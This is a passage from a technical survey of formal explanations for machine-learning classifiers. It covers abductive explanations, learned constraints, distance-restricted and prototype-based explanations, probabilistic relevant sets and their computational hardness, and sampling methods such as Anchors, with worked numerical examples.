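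They also define versions that need less computation because they check only the rows of a dataset. With m rows and n features, the time to find a dataset-based AXp grows in proportion to mn², and the classifier can be a black box. In effect, these versions treat every combination absent from the dataset as impossible. One of their examples uses the classifier (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄) and a sample of six inputs. No row happens to combine x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0, so x₁ = 1 counts as a sufficient explanation for output 1, although the classifier outputs 0 on (1,0,0,0).

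Explanations based on a sample can contradict each other. If the data contain a mouse and an eagle but no platypus, "feeds its young milk" may explain why the mouse is a mammal, and "lays eggs" may explain why the eagle is not. A platypus does both, so the two explanations together imply that it is and is not a mammal.

### Learning constraints from data

Some constraints come from definitions or from an organisation's own procedures, like the bank's watchlist rule. For the rest, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, propose learning short if-then rules from the training data and giving only those rules to the solver. This is a middle course between stating the constraints by hand and treating every unseen combination as impossible.

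The method first removes the class column from the data. It then treats one feature value, such as "marital status = married", as a class to predict from the other features. A MaxSAT solver, which satisfies as many of a set of logical conditions as possible, searches for the shortest rules that hold in every training row. The method repeats this for every other feature value. It also blocks rules that restate an earlier one, as "if A and not C, then not B" restates "if A and B, then C". There can be a huge number of rules, so the user limits the search by time, rule length or the number of rows that support a rule.

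A simplified version of a census dataset yields the rule "if relationship = husband, then marital status = married". The prediction that one man earns at least $50,000 has a single ordinary AXp, consisting of his education, marital status, occupation and relationship. Given the rule, marital status is unnecessary. Under another learned rule, a married man is a husband, so his education, marital status, occupation and sex also guarantee the prediction, although sex was not in the original AXp.

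Yu and colleagues report that their rule learner is about as fast as standard tools for mining such rules. They apply the approach to decision lists, boosted trees and neural networks with binary weights. Explanations from LIME, SHAP and Anchors can be checked for correctness by testing whether the features they highlight fix the class. The measured correctness of these tools can improve considerably when impossible inputs are left out, because this removes some of the counterexamples.

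The rules are exact on the training data, but new inputs may break them. A clerk might forget to put an overdue customer on the watchlist, for instance. If that customer is also new, the bank flags them, and the explanation "not on the watchlist" was wrong to rule this out. The guarantee therefore covers only inputs that satisfy the learned rules. If a share r of all inputs breaks at least one rule, then among the inputs that contain the partial input z,

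P( f(x) ≠ f(v) | z ⊆ x ) ≤ r / P(z ⊆ x).

Suppose r is 1%. If 90% of customers share a partial input, the class differs for at most about 1.1% of them. If only 2% share it, the bound is 50%, because all the exceptions might fall within that group.

A training set with no exceptions to a rule does not show that r is zero. A rule that fails for one input in a thousand has a 37% chance of showing no exceptions in 1,000 independent rows, and a search through many candidate rules will find some that hold in the data only by luck. A single mistyped record can also prevent the method from learning a true rule. Yu and colleagues provide a partial remedy by identifying which rules an explanation used, so that a person can reject the ones that look accidental. Checking only those rules is much easier than checking every rule, but it depends on the person knowing the subject.

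### Explanations that hold near the instance

For images, nobody can write down rules that separate possible pictures from impossible ones. Distance-restricted explanations use a cruder criterion and consider only inputs within a distance ε of the instance. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Distance-Restricted Explanations*, connect them to adversarial examples, which are inputs close to the instance that receive a different class:

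‖x − v‖ ≤ ε and f(x) ≠ f(v).

A set of features is a distance-restricted weak AXp exactly when no adversarial example agrees with the instance on all of them. Any tool that searches for adversarial examples can therefore compute these explanations, and such tools have improved quickly. According to Izza and colleagues, this has let researchers explain networks with a few hundred neurons, up from a few tens. The usual algorithms still make their calls to the tool one after another, possibly thousands of them. This is one remaining bottleneck, so Izza and colleagues look for ways to run the calls in parallel.

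The choice of ε matters a great deal. Izza and colleagues use a classifier with three real-valued features that returns 1 if 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and otherwise 0. Take the instance (1,1,1), which has class 1, and measure distance by adding up the changes to all features. The explanations can be worked out by hand:

| Distance allowed | Features in the explanation |
|---|---|
| ε up to 0.5 | none |
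| ε above 0.5 and up to 2 | {1} |
| ε above 2, or no limit | {1,2,3} |

No adversarial example exists within a distance of 0.5, so the class is certain without fixing any feature. The resulting empty explanation shows that the classifier is robust within that distance, but not why the instance belongs to class 1. At distances above 2, increasing x₂ or x₃ alone can change the class, and the explanation has to include every feature.

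Distance is also a poor measure of what can occur. Adding faint random speckle to a photograph of a dog gives an image close to the original, but a photograph of the same dog in another pose is far away. Restricting inputs to those near the original therefore leaves out almost every other real photograph. Izza and colleagues allow extra constraints on the adversarial examples, which would help where someone can state those constraints.

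### Prototypes instead of pixels

Another response is to stop holding pixels fixed. Some image classifiers convert an image into an internal, or latent, representation and compare its patches with prototypes, patches from training images that are typical of a class. ProtoPNet, the original network of this type, justifies a decision by showing the best-matching prototypes. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, show that this kind of justification can mislead.

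In one example, a network distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins using five prototypes. An image scores 8 for the royal beak, 3 for the emperor's yellow neck patch, and no more than 2 for any other prototype. The weighted totals are 115 for royal and 47 for emperor. The plausible explanation "It has a royal beak" doesn't guarantee this classification, because another image could have the same beak score, with no score above 8, and still be classified as an emperor penguin by 137 to 115.

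An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about the latent representation that guarantees the class for every image where they hold. One way to build such an explanation is to add prototypes from the highest score down, with the understanding that the rest score no higher than the last one added. In the penguin example, two prototypes are enough. If the royal beak scores 8, the emperor's neck patch scores 3 and nothing else exceeds 3, then royal wins by at least 14 points. The neck patch is evidence for the wrong class, but the explanation must include it to show that this evidence is weak.

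For real networks the explanations are much longer. This method needed an average of 8.8 prototypes for handwritten digits, 25 for car models, 41 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) and 239 for CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's usual explanations, which show about ten prototypes, are misleading. The averages make this plausible but do not prove it, since a few very long explanations can raise an average.

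A second method uses the geometry of the latent space. A patch close to one prototype cannot also be close to a second prototype far from the first, so the method can exclude such combinations. On CIFAR-10 this cut the average explanation to 8.7 facts, each about one patch and one prototype. On the bird images, explanations of correct predictions needed 671 such facts, and those of incorrect predictions needed all 98,000. Soria and colleagues attribute this length to the networks, but the method may also contribute, because its bounds still allow combinations of scores that no image produces.

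The network's design does make a difference. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to other prototype networks, including PIP-Net, in which most prototypes have no influence on most classes. On CUB-200, PIP-Net needed 18 prototypes on average, against 314 for ProtoPNet, and was only about one percentage point less accurate. The standard deviation was 38, so some images still needed far more. For two other architectures, the geometric methods timed out on this dataset.

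### Concepts that a person can name

Prototypes have no names, so users have to guess what a patch represents. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses words such as "forest" or "harbour" instead. The method uses CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, to find a direction in the latent space for each word. It erases a concept by removing that direction from the image's representation. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction whichever other concepts are erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction.

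This guarantee covers only versions of one image with some concepts erased. If {forest} explains why the network recognised a deer in one image, the network may still not recognise a deer in other images of forests. Canizales and colleagues test separately how widely the explanations apply. Their main results cover four groups of images, such as correctly classified cars or misclassified trucks. In each group, five or fewer explanations were enough to cover every image with at least one of their erasure methods. The groups left out images for which the erasure procedure failed even when it had nothing to erase. Explanations with one or two concepts generally applied to more images than longer ones. Some common explanations made little sense, such as "fairy" or "coal" when CLIP itself classified satellite pictures of annual crops. Canizales and colleagues take such cases as signs that a classifier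 relies on irrelevant concepts.

With 200 concepts there are 2²⁰⁰ combinations to erase, far too many to check. The algorithms therefore assume that restoring a concept never turns the original prediction into a different one. They then only need to erase every concept outside the explanation at once and run the last part of the network once. Canizales and colleagues support this assumption with experiments but do not prove it. Where it fails, a set of concepts can pass the test even though erasing only some of the other concepts would change the predicted class.

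## How is an explanation defined that holds with high probability instead of always?

A counterexample that cannot occur no longer lengthens an explanation once someone states the right constraint. A rare one still does, because a single odd customer in a million is enough to force another feature into an AXp. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, proposed tolerating such exceptions up to a limit. Their relevant sets are the sets S whose precision reaches the threshold δ:

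P( f(x) = f(v) | xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S ) ≥ δ.

The same idea underlies Anchors, and *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) describes relevant sets as a generalisation of both Anchors and AXps.

In a finite feature space where every input has positive probability, the relevant sets at δ = 1 are the weak AXps, and the minimal ones are the AXps. If the distribution D gives some inputs probability zero, the relevant sets at δ = 1 are the weak AXps under the constraint D(x) > 0.

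For now, we assume that D is known and the features are independent. In the simplest case, D is uniform, so all inputs are equally likely. More generally, each feature's values can have their own known frequencies. Either way, fixing some features doesn't change the distribution of the others, so one can compute precision by filling in the free features independently.

### Adding a feature can lower precision

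For the bank's customer v = (1,0,0), who is new, has nothing overdue and is not on the watchlist, the uniform distribution gives these precisions:

| Features fixed | Customers who fit | Of these, not flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 1, 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

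"Not on the watchlist" has precision 0.75, but "new and not on the watchlist" has precision 0.5. The bank flags a customer off the watchlist only if that customer is both new and overdue. A new customer already meets one of these two conditions, so a flag is more likely. Precision is therefore not monotonic, because adding features to a set can lower its precision.

This breaks the deletion algorithm. For AXps, a feature that the algorithm once had to keep stays necessary for the rest of the run. With δ = 0.7 and the order 2, 1, 3, this is no longer true:

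1. Free feature 2, keeping {1,3}. The precision is 0.5, so feature 2 goes back.
2. Free feature 1, keeping {2,3}. The precision is 1, so feature 1 stays free.
3. Free feature 3, keeping {2}. The precision is 0.5, so feature 3 goes back.

The algorithm ends with {2,3}, although {3} alone has precision 0.75. Removing feature 1 made feature 2 unnecessary, but the algorithm had already tested feature 2.

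Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, settle for locally minimal sets, which are relevant sets that stop being relevant if any single feature is removed. Their published algorithm goes through the features only once, so in the order above it would return {2,3}, which is not locally minimal. Repeating the pass until no more features can be freed fixes this, and takes at most about n² tests for n features.

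A locally minimal set can still be much larger than necessary. For example, a classifier with ten yes/no features might return 0 if exactly nine of them are "yes" and 1 otherwise. If all ten are "yes" in an instance, freeing any one of them makes it "no" half the time, which changes the class. Precision then drops from 1 to 0.5, so at δ = 0.95 the deletion algorithm cannot remove any feature. Yet the empty set has precision 1,014/1,024, or 99%, because only ten of the 1,024 inputs belong to class 0. To find such a set, an algorithm has to free many features at once, and there are exponentially many groups to try.

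### Why small relevant sets are hard to find

A solver can reject a candidate AXp by finding one counterexample, but to reject a candidate relevant set it must determine how many counterexamples there are. If 30 yes/no features are left free, there are about a billion completions to count. A classifier with 30 features in total also has about a billion candidate sets.

Wäldchen and colleagues studied how hard it is to decide whether a relevant set of at most k features exists. Their classifiers were Boolean circuits, which are built from AND, OR and NOT, and all inputs were equally likely. For every δ from 1/2 up to but not including 1, the problem is complete for the class NP^PP, which means it is among the hardest problems in that class. A computer could solve any problem in NP^PP efficiently if it could guess a candidate solution (the NP part), here a set of features, and check it using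 instant answers to majority questions (the PP part), such as whether more than half of all inputs satisfy a formula. Even a perfect SAT solver would not be enough to solve the problem efficiently, unless some complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are the same.

The proof by Wäldchen and colleagues starts from a standard problem in this class, which is to decide whether the first k variables of a formula can be given values so that most assignments to the remaining variables make it true. A relevant set can only fix variables to the values they have in one given instance. The proof therefore gives each of the k variables a twin and uses an instance in which every original is 0 and every twin is 1. Fixing the original then has the effect of choosing 0, and fixing the twin has the effect of choosing 1. If any variable disagrees with its twin, a random bit decides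 whether to invert the output, so those inputs come out true exactly half the time and do not affect which output has the majority. Further steps deal with the limit on the number of features and with thresholds other than one half.

Few users would care about the difference between a precision of 0.95 and one of 0.9499. Wäldchen and colleagues also consider an easier version, in which an algorithm only has to distinguish sets that reach δ from sets that miss it by some margin. Random sampling can then replace exact counting, but it doesn't help choose the set. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor d^(1−α) of the smallest one, where d is the number of features and α is any positive number. This rules out even very weak guarantees, since no set is more than d times as large as a set with one feature.

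Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, states the result in a more concrete form. For any ε > 0, it is hard to distinguish two extreme cases:

- some set of at most n^ε features has precision at least 1 − ε;
- every set with fewer than n − n^ε features has precision below ε.

For 10,000 features and ε = 1/4, the task is to distinguish a classifier for which ten features give a precision of 0.75 from one for which even 9,989 features cannot reach 0.25. Kozachinskiy proves that this remains hard for decision trees, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. The proof adds a very large block of extra features to a tree. The new tree returns 1 if the original tree does or if every extra feature is 1. If no choice of the original features makes the original tree likely to return 1, an explanation has to fix nearly the whole block, because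 each extra feature left free halves the chance that all of them are 1.

These results are about the worst case, but they include decision trees, for which an AXp can be computed in polynomial time. According to Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Arenas and colleagues (2022) proved that finding a subset-minimal relevant set for a tree is NP-hard, even under the uniform distribution. So lowering δ from 1 to 0.99 can make explanations shorter but harder to find. The main positive result that Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) know of is by Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), who showed that a relaxed version of the problem can be approximated in polynomial time for linear functions, which add up weighted features.

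### Classifiers that allow exact counting

Locally minimal sets avoid most of this difficulty, as long as precision is easy to compute. It is easy to compute for a decision tree because every input follows exactly one path. For each path, one multiplies the numbers of values that the features can still take along it and then adds up the products.

Izza and colleagues give an example with three features, two with four possible values and one with two, and the instance (4,4,2). Fixing only the third feature leaves 16 possible inputs, and 15 of them are in the instance's class, so the precision is 15/16, or about 0.94. At δ = 0.93 the third feature is therefore enough, whereas the AXp also includes the first.

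A naive Bayes classifier multiplies the probability of each class by the probability of each feature value within that class. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum of points, and the decision depends on whether the sum passes a limit. Izza and colleagues round the points to whole numbers and use a table to count the completions on each side of the limit, as one would count the ways to pack a bag without exceeding a weight. The running time grows with the size of these numbers, but keeping only three decimal places of the original points barely reduced accuracy in their tests.

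In one of their examples, such a classifier predicts whether a listener is young from which of five radio stations they like. A listener who likes only stations 1 and 5 is classified as young. Stations 1, 2 and 5 form an AXp. Removing station 2 from this set lowers the precision to 7/8, while removing station 1 instead lowers it to 6/8. Station 1 alone gives 9/16. At δ = 0.85, stations 1 and 5 form a locally minimal set.

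The AXp is also a good starting point for the deletion algorithm, because the result is then a subset of the AXp and cannot be longer than the explanation it is meant to replace.

### One set of features for all inputs

Bassan and colleagues found that much of the difficulty comes from explaining one instance at a time. They also consider fixing the same features for every input and averaging the resulting precisions over D, which gives the average precision of a feature selector that always picks those features.

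Under the uniform distribution, fixing the watchlist entry for each of the bank's customers gives an average precision of 0.8125. Fixing "new" as well raises the average to 0.875, although the precision for v falls from 0.75 to 0.5. The precision rises from 0.75 to 1 for the two long-standing customers who are not on the watchlist, and from 0.25 to 0.5 for the flagged customer (1,1,0).

The average can never fall when a feature is added. Consider a group of inputs with the same values on the fixed features, and let p be the share that belongs to class 1. A share p of the group has precision p and a share 1 − p has precision 1 − p, so the group's average is

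p² + (1 − p)².

Fixing another feature splits the group into smaller groups whose shares average to p. Because the formula is convex in p, its average over the smaller groups is at least as high as its value for the original group.

With monotonicity restored, removing features one at a time yields a subset-minimal set. Bassan and colleagues show that this takes polynomial time for decision trees with independent features, and for any classifier that can be evaluated quickly, including a neural network, if a fixed dataset serves as the distribution. Even with a fixed dataset, finding a subset-minimal relevant set for a single instance remains NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles. If the features are independent, adding the most useful feature at each step gives a set whose size is within a provable factor of the smallest, whereas for a single instance no bounded factor is possible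 unless P = NP.

A set of this kind describes the classifier as a whole, so it cannot replace an explanation of one decision. The bank could report that it mostly relies on the watchlist, but customer v would not learn that having nothing overdue mattered in their case. For photographs, the same pixels would have to be informative in every picture, wherever the object is.

### How much shorter the explanations become

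Izza and colleagues measured the gain on decision trees trained on seven public datasets, explaining up to 500 instances of each. Some of the trees were large, with up to 3,261 nodes. All precisions are exact and assume a uniform distribution. The table shows the average number of features in the locally minimal sets, next to the average length of the path that the tree itself uses:

| Dataset | Path | δ = 1 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 | Average precision at δ = 0.90 |
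|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (census incomes) | 10.7 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 95.2% |
| dermatology | 5.1 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 98.8% |
| kr-vs-kp (chess endgames) | 6.6 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 95.4% |
| letter (printed letters) | 11.8 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 97.8% |
| soybean (plant diseases) | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 98.2% |
| spambase (emails) | 8.5 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 92.2% |
| texture | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 99.4% |

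Accepting a precision of 0.95 halves the length of the explanation for the emails and shortens it by about a fifth for the chess endgames. On the other five datasets it removes less than one feature, and for the printed letters even a threshold of 0.90 removes only 0.4 of 8.2 features. On most of these trees, going from the full path to an AXp shortens the explanation more than going from an AXp to a relevant set.

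Locally minimal sets were barely larger than necessary here. On average, they had at most 0.2 more features than the smallest possible sets, and between 96% and 100% of them were subset-minimal. Computing a locally minimal set took at most about a hundredth of a second on a laptop, while the solver needed up to 18 seconds on average to find a smallest one.

Explanations of the naive Bayes classifiers left more room for shortening. Izza and colleagues tested these classifiers on ten datasets with 10 to 37 features and shortened an AXp only if it exceeded a chosen length. With a limit of seven features and δ = 0.95, explanations for two mushroom datasets shrank on average from between 10 and 11 features to just over 5, with an average precision of 96.5%. For two chess datasets, the AXps had about 12 features, and in 36% of cases they found no explanation of seven or fewer features even at δ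 = 0.90.

The limit of seven comes from a classic finding about how many items people can hold in short-term memory. Koriche and colleagues cite research that puts the number of interacting conditions a person can handle at four or five. They discuss the alternative of fixing the number of features in advance and looking for the set with the highest precision. This guarantees a readable explanation, but the user has to accept whatever precision it has.

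### What a precision of 0.95 means to a user

Koriche and colleagues imagine an approved loan applicant whose AXp has six conditions, including income, debt, citizenship and time in employment. Two of them, an income of at least $65,000 and a debt-to-income ratio of at most 30%, together have a precision of 0.98, so 2% of applicants who meet both would be turned down. The precision is a frequency among other applicants, not the probability that this decision was correct or that the two conditions caused it.

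An explanation's precision doesn't identify the exceptions. At a precision of 0.95, the remaining 5% could be scattered at random, or they could be all the applicants from one district. An auditor looking for discrimination would need to examine the exceptions.

A high precision also means less when the class is common. If a bank approves 96% of applicants, the empty set already has a precision of 0.96 for every approved applicant, so at δ = 0.95 the shortest explanation contains no features. For a rejected applicant, the empty set has a precision of 0.04.

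Explanations with exceptions can also conflict. Suppose again that 2% of the first bank's customers who are not on the watchlist are both new and overdue. "Not on the watchlist" then has precision 0.98 as an explanation for not flagging a customer, and "new and overdue" has precision 1 as an explanation for flagging one. A new, overdue customer who is not on the watchlist fits both explanations. Two AXps for different classes cannot fit the same input, because each guarantees its own class.

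In this last example "not on the watchlist" has precision 0.98, whereas under the uniform distribution it had 0.75. Koriche and colleagues use a family of distributions that makes this effect easy to follow. The probability of an input x is proportional to e^(−σh), where h is the number of features on which x differs from the instance. At σ = 0 all inputs are equally likely, and as σ grows the inputs crowd around the instance. For yes/no features, this amounts to changing each one independently with probability 1/(1 + e^σ). For the customer v, the precisions work out as follows:

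| Features fixed | σ = 0 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.375 | 0.910 | 0.987 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.955 | 0.993 |
| 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At δ = 0.95, the smallest relevant set is {2,3} for σ = 0, {3} for σ = 3 and the empty set for σ = 5. When nearly all the inputs considered are copies of the instance, the prediction almost always stays the same even with no features fixed, so the smallest relevant set is empty.

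The uniform distribution has the opposite weakness. It gives every combination of values the same weight, however unlikely, so the 95.2% for census incomes in the table above was measured on made-up people, including husbands recorded as female. The radio example shows how much this can change a result. A naive Bayes classifier contains estimates of how common each combination is, and in this one 95% of young listeners like station 1, against 3% of older ones. Under the uniform distribution, stations 1 and 5 have a precision of 0.875, because one of the eight ways to complete the profile leads to "old". In that completion the listener likes all five stations, which by the classifier's estimates is true of only about 0.2% of those who like stations 1 and 5. Weighted by these estimates, the precision is 0.998, so the pair passes a threshold of 0.99 that it missed under the uniform distribution.

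## Can precision be measured from samples alone?

For photographs or medical records, the features are not independent and nobody can write down D, but a large collection of such data is a sample from D. To estimate the precision of a partial input, one can take the sampled inputs that contain it and compute the fraction that have the same class as the instance. If the question is about f, the classifier supplies the classes, but if it is about the true class c, someone has to label the inputs.

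### How many inputs counting takes

Suppose n inputs contain the partial input, and a share p̂ of them has the instance's class. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far p̂ is likely to be from the true precision p:

P( |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, the right-hand side has to be at most 0.05 when ε = 0.05. This gives

n ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2 · 0.05²) = 737.8,

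so 738 matching inputs are enough, however many features there are and however complicated the classifier is. Confirming a very high precision can take fewer. If the precision were below 0.95, the chance that 59 matching inputs would all share the class is under 5%.

Only inputs that contain the partial input count toward the estimate. Finding 738 matches takes about 74,000 inputs if one in 100 matches, and about 7.4 million if one in 10,000 does. The number of matches needed grows slowly with the number of candidates compared. Choosing among a million partial inputs with 95% confidence in all the estimates at once takes 3,501 matches for each instead of 738, though rare candidates may never get that many.

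In images, almost every useful candidate is rare. If each additional pixel halves the share of images that match, ten pixels leave about one image in 1,000, and 30 leave one in a billion. The share falls more slowly where neighbouring pixels are nearly always alike, as in the black margin around a handwritten digit, and faster in photographs, where a pixel can take many values. A set of only a few pixels recurs often but rarely indicates the class. A patch large enough to show a dog's ear does indicate the class, but probably no other photograph contains exactly the same patch. The only match is then the instance itself, so the measured precision is 1 out of 1, which is worthless as evidence. Wäldchen and colleagues chose two small datasets for their experiments because the information in the selected features can be verified explicitly on them.

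### How Anchors generates its own matches

One can generate matching inputs instead of waiting for them, as Anchors (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) does. The method keeps the instance's values on a candidate set of features, changes the others at random and runs the classifier on the result. The rule for making these changes defines a perturbation distribution. For text, Anchors keeps the candidate's words fixed and perturbs the rest of the document (*Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, 2023). For a table, it can copy the other values from a random row of the training data.

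The search for a good candidate is a beam search, which extends a few promising candidates at a time:

1. List every rule with a single condition that the instance meets, such as "not on the watchlist".
2. Generate perturbed inputs for each rule and compute a confidence interval for its precision. Sample more wherever the intervals are too wide to identify the best few rules.
3. If the lower end of a rule's interval reaches the required precision, accept the rule. If several pass, choose the one with the widest coverage.
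4. Otherwise keep the best few rules, add one more condition to each in every possible way, and return to step 2.

For the bank's customer v = (1,0,0) and a uniform perturbation distribution, the conditions "new", "not overdue" and "not on the watchlist" have precisions of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. A search that keeps one rule at a time therefore continues with "not on the watchlist". Adding "new" to this rule lowers its precision to 0.5, and adding "not overdue" raises it to 1. The required precision is 0.95, so the search ends with {2,3}.

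*Nothing Else Matters* (2016), which presents an earlier version of the method, uses Hoeffding's inequality to decide when one condition is better than the others. *MAnchors* (2025) states the resulting guarantee that the rule reaches the required precision on perturbed inputs, with a confidence level the user chooses.

A rule's precision may be different on real inputs. Suppose 10% of the bank's customers are new, half of the new customers have an overdue payment, and nobody else does. Watchlist status is unrelated to being new or overdue. Among real customers, "new and not on the watchlist" has a precision of 0.5. Anchors would keep these two values and copy the payment record from a random customer. Only 5% of all customers are overdue, so the estimated precision is 0.95. With a million perturbed inputs, the 95% confidence interval shrinks to about ±0.0014, but it is still centred on 0.95.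 The estimate can also be too low. If new customers are never overdue because the bank doesn't bill them, but 20% of all customers are overdue, the true precision is 1 and the estimate is 0.8.

Papers use the word "precision" for two different quantities. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) defines an anchor's precision over the distribution the instances come from, whereas *MAnchors* defines it over perturbations.

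### Checking Anchors against the classifier

By Ribeiro and colleagues' definition, an anchor settles the prediction near the instance, so that its other values make no difference. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) takes this literally and argues that an anchor should then pass the test for a weak AXp. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) applied a logical test to explanations of boosted trees with 50 trees per class. The table shows how many explanations were "optimistic", meaning that the selected features do not guarantee the prediction:

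| Dataset | Anchors | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| adult | 80.5% | 61.3% |
| lending | 3.0% | 24.0% |
| recidivism | 99.4% | 94.1% |
| compas | 84.4% | 71.9% |
| german | 99.7% | 85.3% |

Anchors only aims for high precision, which a single counterexample doesn't refute, so Narodytska and colleagues counted the counterexamples in 2019. They combined the classifier and the explanation into one logical formula, whose solutions are the inputs that contain the partial input but receive another class. A program called a model counter then estimates the number of solutions without listing them. For the bank and "not on the watchlist", one of the four completions is a counterexample, so the precision is 3/4. According to *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, the likelihood of a wrong prediction was significant for the explanations they assessed.

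This is a fairer test, but it gives every completion the same weight, so a rule can score badly on it and still reach its threshold on the perturbation distribution that Anchors used. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) addresses this objection by running Anchors both with samples based on the data and with uniform samples. Anchors failed to give precise and succinct explanations in either setting. It also often included features that the tree did not test on the instance's path, although that path alone determines the class. A mismatch between distributions therefore cannot fully explain its poor results, at least on these trees.

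Anchors only needs to run the classifier, whereas model counting requires the classifier to be expressed as a logical formula. Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues (2022) point out in *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models* that this requirement severely limits the size and type of classifier that model counting can handle.

### A search with a guarantee on length

Anchors can always reach its precision threshold by adding features, since the set of all features has precision 1. But Koriche and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee a short result. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) gives a simple example of how the search can fail to find one. A classifier has many yes/no features and returns 1 if exactly one of two particular features is "yes". Those two features together always determine the class, but fixing either one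 alone leaves the precision at 1/2, the same as fixing any irrelevant feature. A search that looks for the largest gain in precision therefore has no basis for choosing either of them first, and may add every irrelevant feature before it finds the pair.

Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, avoid such traps by using a constraint solver to make the whole choice. Given a set of samples, the solver searches for the explanation of bounded size that makes the fewest errors on them, but this search is hard.

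Blanc and colleagues keep the step-by-step search but use it to reduce noise sensitivity, the probability that the class changes when each feature has a small probability p of being redrawn at random. For the classifier just described and p = 0.1, noise sensitivity is 0.095. Fixing either of the two relevant features lowers it to 0.05, whereas fixing an irrelevant one leaves it unchanged, so the search can identify the relevant features one at a time. At each step, the algorithm picks the feature that lowers noise sensitivity the most when fixed, and sets it to the instance's value. It stops after a set number of steps and checks the precision of the result by sampling.

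The algorithm in effect follows one path through an enormous decision tree without building the rest. The tree assigns the same class to all inputs on the same path, so if the tree agrees with f on nearly all inputs, the features on a typical path have high precision for f.

The theorem covers yes/no features and the uniform distribution. Let C be the average size of the smallest AXp over all inputs. For all but a chosen share η of inputs, the algorithm finds a set with precision at least 1 − ε. The set's size is bounded by a polynomial in C, 1/ε and 1/η that does not depend on the number of features, and the running time is also polynomial. This is consistent with the earlier hardness results for finding small relevant sets, because the algorithm may fail on some inputs and the bound depends on the average C rather than on the smallest set for the given input.

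For images, the polynomial is far too large to be useful. The proof shows that a classifier with short explanations has an accurate tree of depth at most of order C²/ε⁹. The tree that the algorithm follows may be as deep as the cube of that bound, so the final bound grows at least as fast as C⁶. If C is 10, C⁶ is a million, but an MNIST digit has only 784 pixels, and fixing all of them trivially gives precision 1. The accuracy terms make the bound much larger, because with ε = η = 0.1 the proof needs a tree with an error of about 0.01, which multiplies the first depth bound by 10¹⁸ before the cubing. The algorithm may well return much smaller sets in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

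The uniform distribution is an even bigger problem, because real images are such a tiny fraction of all pixel combinations that they could all fall within the share η of inputs on which the algorithm is allowed to fail. Blanc and colleagues name the assumptions about features and distribution as the main limitation of their work. They do not think these assumptions are inherently necessary, but their work builds on a result about learning decision trees that relies on them.

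### Linear explanations of a neighbourhood

In 2026 Koriche and colleagues proved a guarantee that holds for every instance, not just most. They use the neighbourhood distributions from the previous section, which change each yes/no feature independently with probability 1/(1 + e^σ), so matching inputs are plentiful. A random input agrees with the instance on k given features with probability (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k). For five features, this probability is 1/32 at σ = 0 and about 1/4.8 at σ = 1, so at σ = 1 about 3,500 random inputs contain the 738 matches that counting requires.

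Their explanations are linear functions with at most k non-zero weights. In one of their examples, a model sets a customer's interest rate at 8%, and the explanation is that a low debt ratio contributed −3 percentage points and a short credit history +11. The contributions must add up to the model's exact output for the instance, a condition called anchoring. The explanation covers all inputs with the same weighted sum as the instance. For a classifier, the explanation's relevance error is the share of these inputs that are in a different class from the instance, or 1 minus the precision.

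Minimising the relevance error is NP^PP-hard for neural networks. Koriche and colleagues therefore minimise the fidelity error, the average squared difference between the linear function and f over the whole neighbourhood, divided by 4. Every sampled input helps to estimate it, whether or not it matches. At the inputs that the explanation covers, the linear function equals f(v), so the fidelity error there is the relevance error. Errors elsewhere can only add to the total. Since the covered inputs have a combined probability of at least (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k),

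relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k · fidelity error.

The true fidelity error is unknown, so the full guarantee must also allow for sampling error. With five weights and 100 features, 2.9 million samples are enough to estimate the fidelity error of every permitted explanation to within 0.1, with 95% confidence. At σ = 1, multiplying this 0.1 by the factor of 4.8 gives 0.48, which is hardly better than guessing between two classes. Koriche and colleagues acknowledge that the constants are very conservative, and used 5,000 samples in their main experiments.

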